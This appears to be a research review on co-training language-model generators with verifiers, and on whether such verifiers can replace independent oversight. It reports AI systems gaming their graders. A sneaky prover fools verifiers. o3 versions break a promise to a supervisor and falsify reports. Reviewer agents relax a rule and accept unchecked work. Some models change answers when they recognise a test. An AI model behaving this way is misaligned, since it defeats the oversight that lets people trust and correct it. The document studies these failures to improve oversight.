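Several of the systems also filter their data, but they use different filters. V1-PairRL uses trusted tests to decide which pairs its judge trains on, while CoVerRL uses the model's own verdicts to drop doubtful questions. Even late in training, CoVerRL's filter let through about half of the wrong majority answers, a higher rate than the 40% that ruined Pu's model. CoVerRL's labels still kept improving, probably because its questions came from a fixed set, so no proposer could learn to supply more of the kind that got through.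 We can therefore infer little from Pu's thresholds about how strict a filter on answers needs to be.

### Where anchors are scarce

Anchors are scarcest on tasks such as research questions, long-term plans and moral arguments, where developers most need a model that can judge its own work. If a question has an answer key, ordinary reinforcement learning can already use it, and co-training adds a modest improvement.

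In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters wrote moral arguments and trained on its own judgements of them. Both before and after training, it agreed with human rankings on about 82% of the pairs for which it gave a consistent verdict. Its verdicts were consistent least often when it judged logic and most often when it judged rhetoric. Human rankings are also a doubtful check here, because people can prefer an unsound argument.

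Moonshot assumes for Kimi K2 that skill in judging carries over from tasks with outside checks to tasks without them. It does carry over between similar tasks, such as from one programming task to another. After training CURE, Wang and colleagues had it write tests for training a new model, and the gains were competitive with those from trusted tests. But in none of the eight cases did anyone measure whether a judge trained on mathematics or code becomes more accurate on essays or advice.

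Formal proof checking is a stronger reply, because it gives an exact check even on problems that nobody has solved. Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a reference solution, and LeanPRM's developers used the same kind of check to label proofs in ordinary language. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and most questions in medicine, policy or history can't be stated in a formal language.

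For those questions, developers can pay experts to label a small share of the outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that some outside labels are necessary if the verifier is the only other source of information. Suppose that in one case every accepted answer is right, and in another some are wrong. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the training records are the same, so analyzing them can't tell the two cases apart.

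The paper then tests how many labels are enough. A model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. In other runs, an exact check audited some of the accepted answers, and training pushed the model away from the errors the check found. Accuracy reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were.

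This is encouraging, but auditing a quarter of accepted answers would mean 250,000 audits in a run with a million of them. The task also had one obvious shortcut, so each audited error taught the model about all the others. Errors in research proofs are more varied, and an expert may need hours to find one.

Detecting a problem would take far fewer labels. If 80% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about 6 points. A sample taken before training could also show how prone a system is to inflated verdicts. Zhou multiplies the judge's false-positive rate by the generator's error rate, and this score ranked the tested settings by how much their verdicts later inflated. Before training, Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, compared with 13% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose verdicts later inflated less.

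Expert labels are useful only while experts can recognize the errors. Experts were already slow to do this on the harder proofs that Shao and colleagues collected.

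## Does the verification advantage last over many rounds?

An outside check can keep a verifier accurate for one round of training, but continued improvement requires the verifier to keep its advantage over the model it checks in every round. Song and colleagues saw this advantage almost vanish within two or three rounds, while in CURE it grew during training for two of the three models. A simple mathematical model suggests what could explain the different results.

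### A solver chasing its verifier

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes self-improvement with two numbers. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of the answers a model samples. Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the average negative log-probability of the answers it keeps after scoring them. The model writes 16 answers to each question, drops those that score below a threshold and keeps the remaining one with the highest average log-probability per token. Training on the kept answers makes the model more certain, so both numbers fall.

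The gap between them is G = U_s − U_v. The model of training assumes that the gap drives both changes:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here α and β set how strongly the solver and the verifier respond to the gap, and k and b are constants fitted to the data. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap, −(α − β)(kG − b). When α exceeds β, the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and improvement stops there.

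In the simplest case, with b = 0, the solver's uncertainty falls in total by

αG₀ / (α − β)

where G₀ is the starting gap. Suppose G₀ = 0.2 and α = 1. If β = 0, the verifier never improves, and the solver gains 0.2 and ends where the verifier began. If β = 0.5, the verifier moves ahead as the solver chases it. The solver gains 0.4 and the verifier 0.2 before the two meet. A verifier that improves half as fast as the solver therefore doubles the solver's total gain.

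Co-training can be seen as an attempt to raise β. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the verifier improved only as a by-product of training the solver. RL Tango and similar methods train the verifier directly, using an answer key that provides information the solver's outputs can't.

The formula becomes unreliable as β approaches α. With the same starting gap, it predicts a gain of 2 at β = 0.9, 20 at β = 0.99 and an infinite gain at β = 1, but uncertainty can't fall below zero. Small measurement errors also have large effects, since a β between 0.85 and 0.95 gives a predicted gain anywhere from 1.3 to 4. Larger gains take longer to arrive, too. With k = 1, the gap halves every 0.7 units of time at β = 0 but only every 6.9 units at β = 0.9, and α and β are unlikely to stay constant for that long. If β exceeded α, the gap would grow exponentially, which might describe part of CURE's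 training but couldn't continue.

### What the fitted curves measure

The team trained small Phi and Llama models on their own selected answers for ten epochs, mainly on mathematics. The exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainty well (R² above 0.9). Many kinds of training produce a smooth curve that levels off, so this fit alone is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. A separate plot is better evidence because it shows the gap closing at a rate roughly proportional to its size.

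Lower uncertainty usually went with higher accuracy too. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the MATH training questions rose from 30% to 45% as its uncertainty fell. But for Phi-3.5-mini on the same questions, uncertainty and accuracy had a slightly positive correlation, about 0.17, when it should have been strongly negative. After several epochs, that model was becoming more certain and less accurate. The team suspects that it was learning from wrong answers that it had given high probability.

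After eight epochs on GSM8K, the answers that Llama-3.2-3B selected had become less accurate than its ordinary answers, so its verification advantage in accuracy was negative. The team thinks this happened because the selection rule favoured long answers, which tend to be repetitive.

The equations therefore can't detect joint drift. If a model has learned to answer the earlier question about average speed with 45 km/h every time, its solver and verifier uncertainty are both very low, and the curves would look like those of successful training.

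Sun and colleagues also tested outside data by replacing the model's selected answers to some questions with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Compared with self-training alone, this raised Phi-4-mini's final accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH and 0.1 on GSM8K. It raised Llama's by 3.4 points on MATH but lowered it by 0.8 on GSM8K. In that case, DeepSeek's answers had also made the selected answers less accurate at the start of training.

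The timing of the outside answers had little effect on final accuracy, as the equations predict. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points whether the answers arrived in the first epoch, evenly throughout training or in the eighth epoch. Timing may matter more for corrections to a verifier, because they can go out of date during training, while a right answer to a fixed question stays right.

### Testing every verifier on every round's outputs

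To find out whether the advantage lasts, a developer could save the generator and the verifier after each round. Every saved generator would answer the same held-out questions, and every saved verifier would judge every set of answers. The developer would then grade the answers using a source that neither the generator nor the verifier had trained on, such as an answer key or new expert grades.

Testing each verifier only on its own generator's outputs isn't enough. The invented figures below show why. The first-round generator is right 40% of the time and the third-round generator 80%.

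| Outputs from | Verifier from | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts correct | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 1 | 90% | 30% | 78% | 27 points |
| Round 1 | Round 3 | 95% | 60% | 62% | 11 points |
| Round 3 | Round 1 | 90% | 50% | 82% | 8 points |
| Round 3 | Round 3 | 98% | 70% | 84% | 5 points |

The verifier has become more lenient, but a developer who tested each version only on its own round would see accuracy rise from 78% to 84%. The answers also improved, as in CoVerRL, so a verifier that accepted every answer would be right 40% of the time in round 1 and 80% in round 3. On the third-round outputs, the old verifier would still be the more useful filter, even though it would get fewer verdicts right.

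The advantage normally falls somewhat as the generator improves, because there are fewer mistakes to filter out. A verifier that kept the acceptance rates in the table's first row would add only 6 points to a generator with 90% accuracy. Song and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing the advantage by the room left for improvement. In the table, that share falls from 44% in round 1 to 24% in round 3, so the generator's improvement doesn't explain the whole decline.

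Researchers can separate changes in the verifier from changes in the outputs by holding one fixed and varying the other. Zhou kept the judge fixed and found that it accepted far more of the wrong answers written after self-training than of those written before. In *V1*'s empty solution loop, programs became obviously broken, so even an old judge would appear to improve.

The full test is practical if grading takes little effort. Ten rounds with 200 answers each need 2,000 grades, and the same grades can be used to test all ten verifiers. But small changes would be hard to detect. If 100 of the 200 answers in a round are wrong, a measured false-positive rate of 30% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

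### ECHO: a critic that follows the agent's mistakes

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, measured how useful a critic was at several points in training. Their method, ECHO, trains two language models together, an agent and a critic that advises it. The agent shops on a simulated website, carries out household or scientific tasks in text-based worlds, or searches for answers to questions.

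The agent attempts a task, and the environment's official scorer grades the attempt from 0 to 1. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes eight separate critiques. The agent then makes a new attempt with each one. GRPO trains the agent on the new scores and the critic on the improvement. If the score goes from s₀ to s₁, the critic earns

log[(1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁)]

The critic receives a reward of 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95. This encourages it to look for the small faults that remain in good attempts.

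The agent's mistakes changed during training. Li and colleagues collected failed attempts at the same held-out tasks from early, middle and late versions of the agent, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe what went wrong. The common causes of failure shifted clearly between phases in the shopping and search tasks, but some early mistakes persisted in the household and science tasks. The critic's advice also became more specific, with the share of critiques that identified a precise error or decision rising from 13% to 42% in shopping and from 10% to 47% in science.

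The team measured the critic's contribution by comparing second attempts made with and without its advice. The table shows how many more points the agent gained with the advice.

| Task | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 5.7 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Science | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The critic's contribution lasted, and it was largest late in training. But each critic advised only the agent from its own phase, and the agent had also become better at taking advice. Its new attempts fixed the fault named in the critique about 75% of the time early in training and more than 90% later. Giving the early critic's advice to the late agent would show how much of the gain came from better criticism.

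In another run, the team froze the critic. The 4-billion-parameter agent then averaged 69.5 over the four kinds of task, compared with 77.9 when the critic kept training and 70.6 with no critic. In shopping, the frozen critic looked helpful at first, but progress slowed later, as one would expect if its advice were going out of date. However, the frozen critic was apparently the untrained starting model, so some of the difference is probably due to its lack of training rather than to outdated advice.

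ECHO is also a favourable case, because the critic always receives the official score and so never has to decide whether an attempt fell short, only explain why. The results show that a critic's advice can stay useful as an agent improves, but leave open whether its judgements would stay accurate without the score.

### A fixed list of criteria loses track of failures

A similar problem arises even when no model weights change. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) improved an agent by editing its harness (the instructions, tools, memory and control code around a language model). They used a rubric to guide the edits.

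In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the model analyses the failures and proposes new criteria. A judge that doesn't know whether an attempt succeeded then checks which criteria the agent violated. The system prioritises criteria that separate failed attempts from successful ones, and proposes up to three changes to the harness. It adopts a change only if the agent's score on separate validation tasks rises by more than 5 points.

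The criteria became more specific as the agent improved. On office tasks, an early criterion required the agent to run the scripts it had written. By the fourth round, the agent had to confirm that the finished file existed under the right name, and by the eighth it had to check that reference files existed before reading them.

Chen and colleagues compared this evolving rubric with a fixed one. The table gives average success rates over five kinds of task.

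| Set-up | Tasks used for improvement | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 54.6% | 44.2% |
| Edited without a rubric | 57.1% | 45.8% |
| Edited with a fixed rubric | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| Edited with an evolving rubric | 62.4% | 53.7% |

The fixed rubric gave almost no improvement on unseen tasks, and it scored 9 points lower than the evolving rubric. That gap is much stronger evidence than the result the team emphasizes, that the fixed rubric did worse than no rubric, because that difference is only 1.4 points and the fixed rubric did better in three of the five kinds of task.

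The team also tracked how many of the current failures violated at least one priority criterion, which is close to testing an old verifier on each later round's outputs. On office tasks, the fixed rubric covered fewer and fewer of the agent's failures, while the evolving rubric kept covering most of them. Coverage alone would be a poor measure, because a criterion that every attempt violates covers every failure. The system therefore discards criteria that nearly all attempts violate, including successful attempts.

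### Comparing scores when the evaluator changes

Updating a verifier makes a model's progress harder to track. If last month's reviewer accepted 60% of the model's papers and this month's stricter reviewer accepts 45%, the papers may have got better or worse.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system to address this problem. It searches for better agents by editing their code, without changing the underlying models' weights, and improves the evaluators in the same search. The search is divided into epochs, and the evaluator stays fixed within each one. At the end of an epoch, the system compares new evaluators with the old one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs graded by humans. If a new evaluator does better, it replaces the old one, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old one.

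The fixed examples make scores comparable across epochs only for roles that can be tested on them, such as the proof graders. The proof writers' scores aren't comparable across epochs, because each epoch's grader scored only that epoch's writers. Iacob and colleagues therefore picked the best writer from each epoch and had a panel of outside judges score them all afterwards.

The results for scientific papers show how misleading a direct comparison could be. Four automated reviewers judged papers by two writers, one from an ordinary search with a fixed evaluator and the other the best writer from the new system.

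| Reviewer | Writer from ordinary search | Best co-evolved writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1% | 5% |
| HyperAgents | 12% | 40% |
| From the ordinary search | 64% | 86% |
| From the new system | 10% | 31% |

Every reviewer accepted more of the co-evolved writer's papers than the other writer's. But if a developer used the third reviewer to score the other writer and the HyperAgents reviewer to score the co-evolved writer, the score would appear to fall from 64% to 40%.

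The measured advantage also depends on whether the graders are independent of the writer. On olympiad proofs, a panel of three graders gave the co-evolved writer 4.33 out of 7 and a hand-designed system 4.07. One of those graders came from the same search as the writer. Without that grader, the writer scored 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

A fixed set of examples also can't show how an evaluator handles outputs unlike those in the set. The reviewer from the ordinary search was tested on human papers, and it accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. In response, the new system collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind. That removes an obvious bias if the AI-written and human papers are equally good, but nobody had established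 that they were.

### Gains slow down even with a perfect verifier

These studies treat an outdated evaluator as the obstacle to further progress. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, removed that obstacle by choosing a task with an exact and free verifier. A 4-billion-parameter model saw two examples of a text transformation, such as shortening a full name to initials, and had to write a program that did the same to other texts. An interpreter ran each program on examples the model hadn't seen.

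In each round, the model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi trained the next version only on the programs that passed. The table shows how much each round raised the share of test tasks for which at least one of eight programs was right, averaged over four separate runs.

| Test tasks | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | +7.2 points | +1.9 points |
| Harder | +5.1 points | +2.8 points |

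The gains shrank even though the verifier made no mistakes. A test with more attempts suggests that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it already found fairly often, but made some rarer solutions harder to find. In one run, training raised success on the easier tasks from 46% to 53% with eight programs per task. With 64 programs per task, the starting model, from before the two rounds, solved 68% and the trained model solved 61.5%. The starting model also did better with 64 programs in the other three runs, and on the harder tasks.

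A verifier can only select from what the generator produces, so even a perfect verifier can't reward a correct program that never appears in training. Sun and colleagues saw a milder version of this narrowing, in which the share of questions with at least one correct answer among many fell slightly.

Strozzi also trained a critic to choose among programs that fitted both visible examples. The critic raised the starting model's success rate by 9 points, entirely on tasks where the candidate programs gave different outputs on the hidden examples. As the generator trained, its candidates differed in this way less often, so the critic's choice made a difference less often. A shrinking advantage therefore does not prove that a verifier is getting worse, and a round-by-round test should also record how varied the answers are.

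These results come from one small model, one artificial language and two rounds of training. The method also gave the model no incentive to explore unusual solutions. Strozzi contrasts this method with ProRL, a much longer reinforcement learning run that reportedly solved problems its starting model never could. Slowing gains may therefore be specific to this kind of training rather than a feature of self-improvement in general.

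### How long the published runs last

Most language-model experiments that measure training in rounds run for one to ten. Wu and Raghunathan completed one cycle of Self-Trained Verification. Strozzi's model and the first self-rewarding model each trained on their own outputs for two rounds, Tang and colleagues' critic trained for three, and Meta-Rewarding ran for four. The examples in *When the Critic Falls Behind* reach the ninth round, and Sun and colleagues fitted their curves to ten epochs.

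Reinforcement learning training is usually measured in steps, each of which uses a fresh batch of outputs. RL Tango's main comparison ran for 200 generator steps, with about 67 updates to the verifier, and PRIME's ran for 240 steps. A step changes the model much less than a round does, so step counts and round counts aren't interchangeable.

Short runs can't show whether an advantage lasts. In the worked example from Sun and colleagues' equations, raising β from 0 to 0.5 doubles the solver's eventual gain from 0.2 to 0.4. But after one unit of time, with k = 1, the solver has gained 0.13 with β = 0 and 0.16 with β = 0.5, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide that difference. Some failures also appear late, such as the collapse that He and colleagues saw after about 1,000 steps, five times the length of RL Tango's main comparison.

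## Can a jointly trained verifier replace independent oversight?

Suppose a jointly trained verifier kept its advantage round after round. Developers might then want to drop independent oversight, meaning checks by people or other models whose verdicts never feed into the generator's training. Whether they safely could depends on which of three jobs they need the verifier to do:

- It can raise task scores, by training the generator or choosing among its answers.
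- It can catch the mistakes that remain in the finished model's answers.
- It can catch conduct that the developers would reject but the reward doesn't penalize. For example, a programming agent might pass every test by using a tool it had promised its supervisor not to use.

A verifier's success at one job is weak evidence that it will succeed at the others. A verifier that accepts 98% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones can still raise scores, because it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but as a safeguard it would miss most mistakes. The eight cases give good evidence that co-training raises scores and mixed evidence that the resulting verifiers catch mistakes. None of the cases tests conduct outside the reward, and a verifier trained to predict an answer key gets no reward for detecting a broken promise.

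### Knowing the generator's errors and sharing them

The argument for joint training is that the verifier learns the generator's typical errors from its latest outputs, while a frozen verifier falls behind, as PRIME's did. A jointly trained verifier can also read every output, which people can't.

The argument against relying on a jointly trained verifier is that it is too close to the generator. Sharing weights or training data gives them the same misconceptions, and the generator is trained to get that particular verifier's approval, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones the verifier misses. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:" because its judge accepted them, though anyone outside the training loop would have noticed the problem at once.

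Both arguments can be right. A co-trained verifier may catch more errors than an outside check, but the outside check is still useful if it catches some that the co-trained verifier misses.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and each of two checks misses 20% of the errors. With one check, 2% of all outputs are undetected errors. The value of adding the other depends on the correlation ρ between their misses. By the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, the chance that both miss a given error is

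0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

| Correlation of misses | Errors missed by one check that the other also misses | Undetected errors, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 2.0% |

Training can make the situation worse than the table suggests. If the generator learns to make only errors that the co-trained verifier accepts, the verifier catches none of them. An outside check that still missed 20% of errors would cut the share of outputs with undetected errors from 10% to 2%. But the outside check's miss rate may rise too. In Zhou's self-rewarding experiment, the answers that Qwen3-4B learned to write also convinced more judges from other model families.

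How correlated are real judges? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, at which the two checks in the example would leave undetected errors in 1.0% of outputs. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

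k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the source of the earlier figure that nine judges are worth about two independent votes. An unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the shared difficulty of the questions explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

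### Judges from other model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for using a verifier from a different model family. The study tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to social science, and measured the verification advantage for different pairs of generator and judge. This advantage was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. Training two Qwen families to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

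Strong reasoning models may gain little from judging their own answers because they already check their work as they solve a problem, so the remaining mistakes are ones the same model has already missed once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of pairing a generator with a judge from another model family. When a strong model judges itself, the generator is strong, but its average for other families includes many weaker generators, whose mistakes are easier to spot and whose accuracy has more room to improve. Lu's team also used ordinary models as judges, not verifiers trained alongside a generator.

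*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* provides separate evidence that judges favour models similar to themselves. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But when the same questions were multiple-choice, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

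Hossain and colleagues, however, found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. This is compatible with Lu's result, because Hossain's team compared judges with each other and Lu's team compared judges with generators. A model can be especially lenient towards its own answers and still make the same mistakes as other companies' models when it judges another model's answers.

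Changing model families helps, but not much. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images and found that their successes and failures had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. If the two checks in the example had those correlations, choosing the second from another family would cut undetected errors from 1.5% to 1.2%. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two commercial "decision models" and finds that their errors are also correlated, though disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the overlap.

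### Prover–verifier games: keeping the work readable

People's errors may overlap less with a model's, but people can only check work they can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), an early example of co-training. They first trained a model on school-level mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work.

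The team then trained the model as a "prover" with two roles. It was rewarded for convincing a verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. In each round, the team used known answers to train a new verifier on a mix of solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against that verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier was a much weaker model, with a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute.

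After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as the original model's, and the helpful solutions were correct more often. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for correct answers, a gap the team calls the legibility tax. The sneaky role also needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted three kinds of attack, at least for the 8,000 steps each attack lasted.

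When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard for people to judge. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, although they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. If they are right, using one model in both roles removes the pressure a weaker verifier puts on the prover to write solutions that a less capable reader can check.

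The experiment used easy problems with known answers and covered only mistakes. A readable solution can still leave out how the model reached it.

### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a generator to put what its grader rewards ahead of what its developers want. This is hard to detect in training, because a model with either priority behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two priorities by changing what a model believes about its grader.

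The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned from them that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by using a file-editing tool, and made them promise a supervisor not to use it.

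The team ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Before it had seen any documents, the late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Results were similar in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

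The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. These results come from one training run, and the trend on simple matters of coding style was clear in only two of the four main evaluations. A finished product that has had safety training may behave differently.

When a co-trained verifier's scores serve as rewards, the verifier is part of the grader. If it rewards only working programs, a model that aims for high scores will break a promise when doing so helps it produce a working program. Rewarding honesty as well should help where the verifier can detect dishonesty. But a model that behaves honestly only to score well would get the same scores as an honest one, so more training on those scores can't teach the verifier to tell them apart.

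### When approving unchecked work pays

A verifier can also learn to neglect its duties. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two AI agents that, in each of ten episodes, complete a task and then review each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept work only after receiving the complete log of how its partner did it. But the logs are too long to send, so the agents should always reject.

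After each verdict, the agents learn whether the work was right, and a verdict that matches earns 10 points. If the partner is right with probability p, accepting without the log earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The agents were right in about 87% of cases, so breaking the rule by accepting without the log earned 8.7 points on average and following it earned 1.3. None of the agents broke the rule in the first episode. As the feedback accumulated in their memory, they wrote notes to themselves that relaxed the rule, and soon both were accepting everything. The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, did this in 65% of episodes.

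Penalizing the acceptance of bad work doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting bad work. Accepting without evidence still pays unless

λ ≥ (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty has to be about 11 at p = 0.87 and 196 at p = 0.99, because a verifier gains more from blindly trusting the generator as the generator improves. Giving right and wrong work equal total weight, as RL Tango partly does, would remove this gain, but a verifier without evidence would then get the same reward for accepting as for rejecting.

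PROVE's reward instead depends on whether the reviewer has the full log. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one −1. Without it, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even if the work was right. The model also trains on its own tasks so that learning to review doesn't make it worse at them. After fewer than 200 training interactions, both agents accepted without the log in only 1% of episodes, and task success barely changed. With an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained reviewer.

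In a version where logs could be sent, the agents accepted 92% of the work once the log had arrived, the same as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. Joint training can therefore teach a verifier to behave well even when the feedback it sees encourages the opposite. But the developers had to specify the misconduct in advance, and a program could check whether the log had arrived. Developers can't specify misconduct that nobody has thought of, or write a program to check for it.

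### Combining joint training with outside checks

Developers can keep a co-trained verifier for training and add a second verifier whose scores are never used as rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a panel of three models from different companies in this way. On medical questions, the share of criteria newly credited by the weaker training judge but rejected by all three panel models rose from 39% to 65%. The generator also got worse on a separate medical benchmark after step 200.

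*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar routine, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the generator every 20 steps. A constant bias in either judge can't widen the gap between their scores, so a widening gap is a useful warning. A gap that doesn't widen is less reassuring, because a trick that fools both judges raises both scores. Gorbett and colleagues show that when models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect.

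The outside verifier also needs to be able to penalize flaws that the reward leaves out. In the medical and scientific experiments, when the generator was trained with a strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained generator, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained generator's responses had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. An outside verifier that uses the same rubric would score this change as an improvement.

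A verifier whose scores are kept out of the generator's reward can still keep up with the generator if developers retrain it on people's grades of the generator's latest outputs. It would then learn to recognize the generator's current errors without the generator learning to exploit it. However, if developers repeatedly choose the training settings whose outputs the verifier scores highest, they reintroduce some selection for generators that exploit it.

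Zhou's hidden-answer procedure can be used to audit short answers, but it doesn't cover how the generator behaved while producing a correct one.

Formal checking covers errors in reasoning most thoroughly, because training can't change the rules of logic. People still have to confirm what the formal statement means and make sure that the checking software works properly. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, treats these as separate questions.

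*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined about 10,000 formal problems from five sets and their variants. Automatic tools flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them. Some statements left out a necessary condition, and others used whole-number subtraction, in which 2 − 3 equals 0. A bug in older versions of Lean also made at least three invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear to have been accepted. Training a generator on Lean's verdicts rewards it for exploiting such loopholes.

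A correct proof can also rest on a wrong description of the world. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tests formal checks on claims about a game. The checks rejected all 12 invalid proofs but detected none of the errors planted in the model of the game's rules. A program can likewise meet its formal specification even if the agent that wrote it broke a promise.

Expert review of random samples can cover both mistakes and conduct, including conduct nobody thought to put in a rubric. It can also measure how often the other checks miss the same errors. In the earlier example, assuming both checks accept every correct output, experts who reviewed 1,000 accepted outputs would find about 4 errors if the checks' misses were independent and about 13 if their correlation was 0.5. There is a limit to how much a co-trained verifier can reduce this work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that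 when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, using the judge's verdicts can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

The samples should come from the model's ordinary work, because Højmark and colleagues saw models change their answers when they recognized a test. Reviewers also need to see the model's actions as well as its final answer, or they will miss a promise the model broke while producing a working program. Even then, they are likely to miss rare misconduct. If it occurs in one output in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a case.
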